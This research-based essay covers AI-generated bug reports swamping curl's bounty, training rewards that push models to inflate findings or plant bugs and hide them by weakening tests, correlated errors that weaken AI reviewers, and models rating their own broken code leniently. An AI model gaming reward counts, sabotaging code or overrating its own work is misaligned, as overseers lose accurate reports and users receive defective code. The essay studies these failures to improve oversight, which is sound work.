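Curl's bounty began in April 2019. Six years later it had brought in 520 reports, of which 78 were confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 were bugs with no security impact, according to a post by Stenberg (username bagder). The maintainers had marked only 11 as "AI slop", their term for worthless AI-written reports. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities then fell from above 15 percent in earlier years to below 5 percent in 2025. In January 2026, the project received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's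 *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

Curl ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice reproduced in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

The same condition applies to false reports as to planted defects, and it explains the flood. Curl's average reward was about $1,150. If one fabricated report in a thousand got past the maintainers, each would be worth $1.15 on average to its sender. Holterhoff (2026) says in *AI Slop & the Vulnerability Treadmill* that generating a report costs pennies and checking it takes an expert an hour. The sender would therefore profit from sending a thousand reports, and curl would spend about a thousand hours checking them. Stenberg considered charging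 a fee for each submission, which would have raised the sender's costs. He decided against it because international payments are a burden to administer and some people with real findings wouldn't pay.

Reports to curl fell sharply in February, after the payments stopped. They picked up again in March, but most were now good. According to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*, the confirmed share returned to about 15 or 16 percent even as the volume doubled, and nearly every report showed signs of AI. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day.

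Curl's reports got better after it ended the bounty, but it also changed its reporting system twice in those months, and the models were improving. Maintainers of dozens of other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better models account for much of it. Removing the bounty probably mainly discouraged people who were sending in junk for money, and it did not reduce the maintainers' workload for long. Curl closed its intake in July to give them a rest, and by early October it had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

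Other programmes had similar trouble. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low-quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* notes that Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its open-source programme.

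The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme that had paid curl's rewards, paused for a different reason. HackerOne, the company behind it, said AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Node.js' *discontinuing security bug bounties* says the project ended its rewards because this funding had stopped. Some companies still think a bounty is worth the trouble. Screenly received 331 reports in under six months and confirmed 39 vulnerabilities, or 12 percent. Holterhoff quotes its co-founder calling the programme "essentially an ongoing free pen test" (a pen test is a simulated attack).

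### Training rewards that count findings

A company can unintentionally create the same incentives in a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If inflated findings raise the score, training makes them more likely, even if the developers don't want them and the model has no financial motive.

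Return to the yen change with five real defects. One version of the reviewer posts four comments, three of them correct. Another posts ten, four of them correct. The better score depends on how the developers treat the false positives:

| Scoring rule | Four comments, three correct | Ten comments, four correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per comment | 4 | 10 |
| 1 point per real defect | 3 | 4 |
| 1 point per real defect, minus 0.1 per false positive | 2.9 | 3.4 |
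| 1 point per real defect, minus 0.5 per false positive | 2.5 | 1 |

With a deduction of more than 0.2, the shorter review scores higher. The developers also need a way to tell which comments are correct. If another model judges the comments, training may favour false findings that sound convincing.

Product metrics can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose a team tests two versions of its reviewer and keeps the one whose comments developers resolve more often before merging, the measure behind Cursor's 80 percent figure. Developers can correct a misspelled name in seconds, but may postpone fixing a design flaw that needs a week of rewriting. After several rounds, the reviewer could end up favoring misspelled names over design flaws, even though each decision looked reasonable.

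Training could even lead a model to create defects for itself to find, if it learned both to write and to review code and its developers added the two scores together. Suppose the author gets 1 point when its code passes the tests, and the reviewer gets 1 point for each defect it finds. Clean code earns 1 point in total, while code with a bug that the tests miss and the reviewer catches earns 2. Deducting 1 point from the author for each such bug removes the advantage. Deducting 2 rewards the model for hiding bugs, because the total is then 0 if the reviewer reports the bug and 1 if it doesn't. Scoring each role separately avoids both problems, as long as the author gains nothing from the reviewer's findings. AI companies rarely publish the rewards they use to train their commercial models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has made these mistakes.

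Researchers reward a model for making bugs as a way to teach it to fix them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a single model as both a bug injector and a solver. The injector explores a real code repository, works out how to run the tests, breaks something, and removes or weakens the tests that would expose the damage. The solver receives the broken code and the missing tests, and has to make all the tests pass. It earns +1 for a complete repair and −1 otherwise.

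The injector's reward depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed. It gets −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks, −0.8 if every attempt or no attempt succeeds, and 1 − 1.8*s* in between. It gets 0.82 for a bug the solver fixes once in ten attempts, 0.1 for one it fixes five times, and −0.62 for one it fixes nine times. The reward is therefore highest for bugs that are very hard but possible to fix.

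The checks guard against useless bugs by running the code. The original software must pass a minimum number of tests, and the bug must change enough files and make enough of those tests fail. Weakening the tests must hide some of the failures. The system then restores each changed file separately while leaving the others broken. If no failing test then passes, that file contributed nothing to the bug, and the system rejects the whole submission. To stop the solver from cheating, the researchers delete the version history, where it could find the original code, and restore the original test files before scoring the repair.

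Even so, when instructed only to introduce bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It learned more when instructed to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes. The full method raised the model's score by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real programming tasks. Rewarding the injector only for passing the checks worked almost as well as the more elaborate reward. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single success rate is too noisy for the model to learn from it what makes a bug hard.

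Wei and colleagues deliberately reward the model for creating bugs, which stay in a closed test environment. Their experiment measured how well the model completed programming tasks, and offers no evidence that it plants bugs in ordinary work. The experiment does show that developers can train a model to create bugs and hide them from tests. Wei and colleagues warn that people could misuse this ability to produce vulnerable code, and *SWE-growth* (2026), a later project of the same kind, gives a similar warning.

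### Barring the author from the bounty

Bug bounties usually exclude the people who wrote the code. An author could add a flaw in minutes and claim the reward for reporting it, while an outsider has to search for one that may not exist. The author would also run little risk, because a planted bug looks like an honest mistake. Even an honest author would be paid extra for correcting work that a salary already covers. A company can easily check a claimant's name against its payroll and the version history, though an author can still tip off a friend and split the reward.

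Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays maintainers of open-source projects to fix reported flaws, according to Holterhoff. This gives maintainers a slight interest in having flaws to fix, but they can't collect money just by announcing a flaw themselves, because they are paid for resolving reports.

To apply the same bar to a model, the buyer would need a record of which model wrote each line. Version histories often lack this record, and it would have to survive later edits. The bar should also cover the whole company that sells the author model, because the company receives the money. Otherwise Anthropic could have one Claude model write the code and collect a bounty when another Claude model found the bugs. If a reseller passes part of the fee back to the author model's developer, the bar should cover that share too.

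An independent researcher who uses Claude to find a bug that Claude wrote is a different case. The researcher had no influence over the code, and excluding such researchers would lose real findings. Anthropic would earn money from the tokens used, but it would earn the same from an unsuccessful search of the same length.

Suppose that a provider charges $20 per finding and reports ten defects. Six are in lines its own model wrote, three are in lines employees wrote, and one is in a line that both the model and an employee edited. Under a strict rule that excludes findings in any line the model wrote or edited, the buyer pays for three findings, or $60 instead of $200. The provider could still review its own model's code, but it would now have a reason to concentrate on the employees' lines, because only those findings earn a fee. A fixed fee for the whole review would remove that incentive,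 but finding serious flaws in its own model's work would still embarrass the provider.

Similarly, the provider should never raise the author model's score in training because a reviewer found a defect. A buyer can enforce the payment rule with its own records, but only the provider knows how it scored the model.

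## Why models miss the same defects

A second reader helps only by catching errors the first one missed. Two proofreaders who each overlook one typo in ten will together overlook one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, and one in ten if they miss the same typos. Language models' misses partly overlap, so a pair of models falls somewhere between these two cases.

### How many defects get past both models

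Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a defect could arise, such as the line that converts yen. The author model writes a defect at 10 percent of them. The reviewer would overlook a defect at 20 percent of them, whether or not the author model put one there. A defect goes undetected wherever the two sets overlap.

If the sets are unrelated, the reviewer overlooks 20 percent of the author model's 100 defects, so 20 escape. Their actual overlap depends on the error correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when the sets overlap only as much as chance predicts and 1 when they are identical. If the author model errs at a share p₁ of the places, the reviewer at a share p₂, and both at a share s, the definition is

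ρ = (s − p₁·p₂) / (√(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂)))

Solving for s gives the rate of shared misses:

s = p₁·p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂))

The term p₁·p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap due to correlation. In the example, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.4, so s = 0.02 + 0.12ρ. The value of s cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because a defect escapes only if both models go wrong.

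| Error correlation | Escapes if the reviewer overlooks 20 percent | Escapes if the reviewer overlooks 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 51 | 33 |
| 0.36 | 63 | 42 |
| Highest possible | 100 | 100 |

The two middle correlations in the table come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The average was 0.36 for two models of the same family (one developer's line of related models, such as Llama) and 0.26 for models of different families. The models were judging true-or-false claims, so the table is an illustration and not a forecast for code.

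Replacing the same-family reviewer with an equally accurate one from another family catches 12 more defects. Keeping the same family but halving the share of defects the reviewer overlooks catches 21 more, so accuracy can matter more than family. A same-family reviewer that overlooks about 14 percent of defects does as well as one from another family that overlooks 20 percent. A team that switches families loses the whole benefit if its new reviewer overlooks 28 percent.

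The formula also implies that recall measured on randomly planted bugs can overstate how many of the author model's own defects a reviewer catches. In this program, the first reviewer would catch 80 percent of the planted bugs but, at a correlation of 0.36, only 37 of the 100 defects that the author model makes.

### Programs written apart that fail together

An aircraft once crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, according to Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers describe the risk of such common-cause failures with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. Suppose a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and so does its backup. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail once in 10,000 attempts.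 With a beta factor β of 10 percent and a failure rate q, both fail at a rate of about

β·q + ((1−β)·q)² = 0.001 + 0.00008

or once in roughly 930 attempts. For rare failures of equally reliable parts, the beta factor is almost the same number as ρ. Engineers commonly assume values between 1 and 10 percent for hardware, well below most of the correlations that researchers have found between language models.

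A backup pump helps because parts wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and a second copy of a program has the same defects as the first. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* distinguishes physical wear from design faults in this way. To get some benefit from redundancy in software, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the output that most versions agree on.

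Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran each one on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that if the failures were unrelated, at least two programs would have failed together on 127 inputs.

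About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at both universities made them. Several programs checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. More than one student remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. The most experienced programmer in the group also made several of the common mistakes.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. When they asked the students which parts had given them trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggested that compilers and tests may remove the unusual mistakes first, leaving the common ones behind. Coding agents run tests before they submit their work, so the same could happen to their code.

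Eckhardt and Lee had worked out the mathematics of shared difficulty in 1985. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 places are easy, and any author gets each of them wrong 5 percent of the time. The other 100 are hard, and any author gets each of them wrong 55 percent of the time. Each author errs at 10 percent of the places overall. Two authors who never communicate will both err at an average of

900 × 0.05² + 100 × 0.55² = 32.5

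places, compared with 10 if all places were equally hard. That is a correlation of 0.25, although nothing connects the authors except the problem. In general, the rate of shared errors is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of difficulty from place to place. Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to teams that use different methods. If the places that are hard for one team are easy for the other, the correlation can fall to zero or even below it.

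Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the missile experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using five coding agents that ran 23 models in total. The agents wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 test cases. Of those 48, 27 made no errors in a million further tests. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115 such inputs.

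Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points but instead calculated the circle passing through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

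Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, mainly because the majority overruled a few very bad programs. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same mistake outvote the third.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. This is the best evidence here that using a different model provides a benefit that using a second copy of the same model doesn't.

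Both experiments compare one author's mistakes with another's. Reviewing is easier than writing in one respect, because the reviewer can examine finished code. The models that Blain and Noiseux tested recognised most of the flaws in their own code, so a model that makes a mistake may still recognise it during review.

### Different developers, same wrong answers

Most research on language models uses exam questions or asks models to judge short texts, because those tasks have known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford University. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a leaderboard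 run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Kim and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predicted this agreement. On HELM, a shared developer was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement, and a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy with 13.5 points more. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with an increase of 6.6 points, a shared base architecture with another 7.6, and higher accuracy with 5. Models from the same company therefore make more similar mistakes, but accurate models do too, even when they come from rival companies.

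Models from different developers can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A customer who bought one to check the other would have had a checker from a separate company but almost no independence between the models.

They also showed how shared errors distort a judge's marks. They used one developer's best model as the judge and marked other models' answers against its own. This gave too much credit to models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The marking was mechanical, so leniency toward related models played no part.

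Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether mistakes become more similar as models improve. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of the questions anyway. The researchers used a score of the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

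which is 0 for independent models. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how much probability each model gave to each option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the group, the more similar its mistakes were.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer to a prompt in 400 pairs with a known preference. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66 percent of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.20. The correlation was about the same for pairs of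 leading models from different companies (0.42) as for pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Using the averages for each group, the shared-miss formula gives about 53 shared errors per 1,000 for two leading models from different companies and about 48 for a leading model paired with a small one, even though the small one is wrong three times as often. A weak but different reviewer can therefore let through about as few errors as a strong and similar one. The weak reviewer would probably also raise many more false positives, which the formula doesn't count.

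### Nine judges, about two votes

A buyer might hope to solve the problem by adding reviewers. Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated opinions are worth. If each of *n* judges has errors with variance *v*, the average of their errors has a variance of v·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges. The average for *m* independent judges has a variance of v/m. The panel is therefore worth

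m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As the panel grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.36, two reviewers are worth 1.5, and any number of reviewers are worth less than 2.8.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes.

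The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent of the items.

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest was Claude and Gemini at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the panel's effective size fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

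Even so, a panel worth two or three independent votes can be useful. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) used seven models with three different prompts each to check 12,726 product descriptions at Amazon, for instance whether a laptop stand was really silver. These 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority was more accurate than any single judge. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts. These accuracy figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers accepted most labels without human review when the panel agreed with them.

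A team can also use a panel without taking a vote. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so at least one was right on the other 949. The best judge alone was right on 718. A vote discards a correct answer that only one judge gives, but a developer can check a single reviewer's correct comment against the code and fix the defect. Some of those lone correct answers were probably lucky guesses among three options, and a team that reads every reviewer's comments also has to read every reviewer's false positives.

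### How much a different family helps

Gorbett and colleagues measured the benefit of switching model families most directly. They had 15 open-weight models judge the same true-or-false claims in five datasets. For each of 498 combinations of two models and a dataset, they counted how often both models accepted a false claim. They used both the models' text answers and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity.

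The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 come from one type of probe, in which pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9 percent. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

The benefit is so small because about half of the shared errors came from the formula's p₁·p₂ term, which doesn't depend on correlation. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to mixed pairs. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, shared errors were 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across families on the first probe, and 8.4 percent in both cases on the second.

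Individual pairs differed much more, with shared errors ranging from 0.5 to 29 percent. A buyer would learn far more by testing the particular author model and reviewer together than by checking that they come from different companies.

These results don't apply directly to a model that reviews its own code. The same-family pairs were different models, such as a small Llama and a large one, and two copies of one model are likely to have more in common. Hossain and colleagues trained the same Qwen model twice with different random seeds, and the two versions had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Gorbett and colleagues also had models judge fixed claims that neither model had written, and they say that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. Kohli notes that the correlation could be different in code review.

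### Where the correlation comes from

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and code, so the models can all learn the same habit, such as multiplying every price by 100. No study described here tested this by changing the original training data and measuring the effect on errors, and developers rarely disclose enough about their data for outsiders to run such a test. Human programmers in the missile experiment also made the same mistakes as one another, so errors can be correlated without a common training set.

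Another possible cause is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. The trained model can pick up the other's mistakes along with its skills. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers so that distillation within a company wouldn't distort their results, and the models' mistakes still became more similar as accuracy rose. Distillation between companies could still contribute. It might also explain the near-identical models from Google and Writer, but so could other arrangements the companies haven't made public.

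Later stages of training may matter too. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect by training three small models to be better judges, but the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Their training run was very short, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from the far longer training of commercial models.

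Shared difficulty is the explanation with the best theoretical support, but studies that tried to measure its effect found it to be small. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed about equally. If difficulty for people were the cause, the correlation between judges' errors should have remained, but it dropped from 0.39 to 0.06. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the small models made mistakes. Adjusting for this difficulty left the average correlation among the leading models almost unchanged on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

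These tests may be using the wrong kind of difficulty. An item that people and small models find easy could still mislead every leading model, for example because a common misconception appears throughout the training data. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, such an item counts as hard for these models. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that such misconceptions explain why switching model families helps so little. If they are right, shared data and shared difficulty are partly the same cause.

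Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong and two models are right, both appear to have made the same error. This matters most for very accurate models, because they make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10 percent of the labels barely changed their correlation for small models. But for models that are wrong only 8 percent of the time, a few incorrect labels could account for many of the errors they appear to share. A faulty answer key can't explain the circle mistake in the missile programs, because anyone can check the geometry.

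### Finding shared errors without an answer key

A software team usually has no list of the defects in its new code, so it can't calculate the correlation between its author model and its reviewer. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute that uses pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one of these is true. If two models each accept both claims, the tester knows, without doing the arithmetic, that both models have accepted a false one.

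Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of the 10, both also accept the true claim, and these contradictions prove that the models share at least six errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Their answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish these errors from correct answers.

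In the experiments, contradictions exposed 71 to 98 percent of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. The rates were this high partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything, and correcting for this lowered the range to 30 to 78 percent. A model that has learned to answer consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the check finds fewer errors in the models that people would most like to use as reviewers. The check also fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false.

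Further analysis of the same answers cannot recover the hidden errors, because the models would have given the same answers if the false claim in a pair were the true one and their judgement were correct. The researchers had some success using confidence to decide which agreed claims a person should check. With one type of probe, they picked the 10 percent of agreed claims on which the less certain model was closest to changing its answer. About 23 percent of these were false, compared with 10 percent of all agreed claims.

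For the yen code, a tester could ask both models whether the shop charges ¥2,000 for an item priced at ¥2,000, and then whether it charges some other amount. A model that treats multiplying by 100 as normal will answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If the author model and the reviewer both answer this way, their answers match and neither model contradicts itself, but the customer still pays ¥200,000.

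## Whether models go easy on their own work

A reviewer with a blind spot for the yen error misses it no matter who wrote the code. A lenient reviewer would flag it in somebody else's code but lets it through in its own. To tell the two apart, a tester has to show the reviewer equally bad errors in its own code and in code by others. If the reviewer misses them all, the team needs one with different blind spots. If it misses only the errors in its own code, the team may be able to keep the same model and change how it presents the work.

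### Where leniency could come from

A model might rate its own work more highly because it recognises the style. If so, the models best at recognising their own work should favour it most, and disguising the style should remove the preference.

A model might also favour its own writing without recognising it as its own. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word and mostly choose probable ones. If a model also gives higher ratings to text that is predictable to it, it will rate its own text highly, along with similar text from other sources, such as a related model. Hiding the author's name won't prevent this.

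A third possibility is that the model sticks to a position it has already taken. In the original session, reporting the yen error would contradict the agent's reasons for the multiplication. If so, the model would be lenient whenever the conversation presents the work as its own, but not in a fresh session.

Finally, someone could tell the model that it wrote the work. If the statement itself affects the rating, it should do so even when it is false.

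### A preference can be deserved

Most of this research goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could recognise their own news summaries and preferred them. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) report in *Style, Not Self* that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time without special training. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models' self-preference grew. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) attributed self-preference to familiarity instead, because the judges they tested gave higher scores to predictable text whoever had written it.

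A model that prefers its own work may be right, since good models often write better answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with maths problems, factual questions and short programming tasks, where they could check the answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. When only one of the two answers was right and a large Qwen or Llama model chose its own, it was correct about 95 to 97 percent of the time in maths and 81 to 89 percent in the other two kinds of task.

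The same models judged poorly when the mistake was their own. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 86 percent of these cases in maths and 73 percent in factual questions. But the judge had, by definition, already got these questions wrong, and a model that calculates seven times eight as 54 will mark 54 as correct no matter who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a missing comparison that separates self-preference from ordinary judging errors. In cases where the judge's answer was wrong and a rival's was right, they measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference, because the judge would have made the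 remaining errors anyway.

In a repeat of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total, 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference came from judges that were unsure about hard questions and voted for wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. Only 10.4 percent remained after accounting for this effect.

The table gives some of their results for programming tasks. The middle column of figures is the first minus the last.

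| Judge | Votes for its own wrong program | Votes for another model's wrong program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 32.6% | 8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 28.6% | 1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 points |

Seven of the eleven judges still favored their own wrong programs by a statistically significant 1 to 10 points. In this test, leniency toward their own code was much smaller than the first column suggests. Some wrong programs can be more convincing than others, which could distort the comparison. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated it using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results.

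A repeat of the experiment with news summaries showed no self-preference. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends partly on how GPT-5 judges quality.

The two groups also disagree about whether step-by-step reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned this way before deciding. Using the added comparison, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some models but made several Qwen models worse.

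### Some models mark themselves down

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor their own answers over others of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers that 20 other models gave to 100 prompts on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 then chose between its own answer and one whose score was within a quarter of a point. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer whichever came first, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own.

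Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74 percent of the time and other models' answers 43 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19 percent of the time and other models' 42 percent. Only three of the 100 prompts involved code, so a buyer can't conclude that Claude judges its own code harshly.

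Other recent results are also mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested AI judges in seven languages, comparing them with human raters and six unrelated models. Most judges showed extra preference for answers from their own model or family.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than they gave the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every judge liked its selections. The researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining advantage for a judge's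 own selections was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

### Models barely recognise their own code

For recognition to cause leniency in code review, a model must be able to recognise its own programs. Barkhordar and Thapa tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4 Fast and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. They showed each model one program at a time and asked whether it had written that program. The average of a model's accuracy on its own programs and its accuracy on other models' programs ranged from 49 to 58 percent, where guessing gives 50. GPT-5 never said yes in 1,668 attempts.

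The models did better when asked which of two programs was their own, but mainly when theirs was longer. They tended to pick the longer, better-documented program regardless of which model wrote it. GPT-5 correctly picked its own code over Grok's 82 percent of the time, while always picking the longer program would have been right 97.5 percent of the time.

Barkhordar and Thapa asked models which of two programs was better, without telling them which model had written each one. They found one clear case of self-preference. Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75.2 percent of the time, while Gemini, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63.4 percent of the time. The researchers then removed the comments, documentation and type annotations and replaced the local names with generic ones. The programs still passed the same tests, but the 11.8-point gap between the two judges disappeared.

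Claude seems to have favoured documented code more than its own code in particular. It usually chose the documented program even when comparing two other models' work, and it showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which is also documented. However, most of the models were small or fast, and their programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines. A larger model reading a long pull request might be better at recognising its own work.

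Stripped programs still carry signs of authorship. A simple classifier trained on examples could tell GPT-5's from other models' 93 to 96 percent of the time. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) found that replacing a few words of prose with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that the preference returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly. They suspect that models can recognise their own work by its meaning as well as its wording.

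### Reviewing in the same conversation

The clearest evidence that models are lenient toward their own code comes from reviews done in the same conversation where they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to fix real problems in open-source software and then rate how likely their fixes were to be correct. The software's tests showed which fixes worked. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

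The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the model saw the fix in a new conversation, as code supplied by the user. In the second, the fix appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the fix and rated it in a single reply.

The models tended to give the same code higher ratings when the conversation presented it as their own. The increase was larger for fixes that failed the tests than for those that passed, so the ratings became less useful for finding defects. When one model rated fixes in a new conversation, it scored a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one 99 percent of the time. That figure fell to 92 percent when each fix was in the previous reply and to 89 percent when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply.

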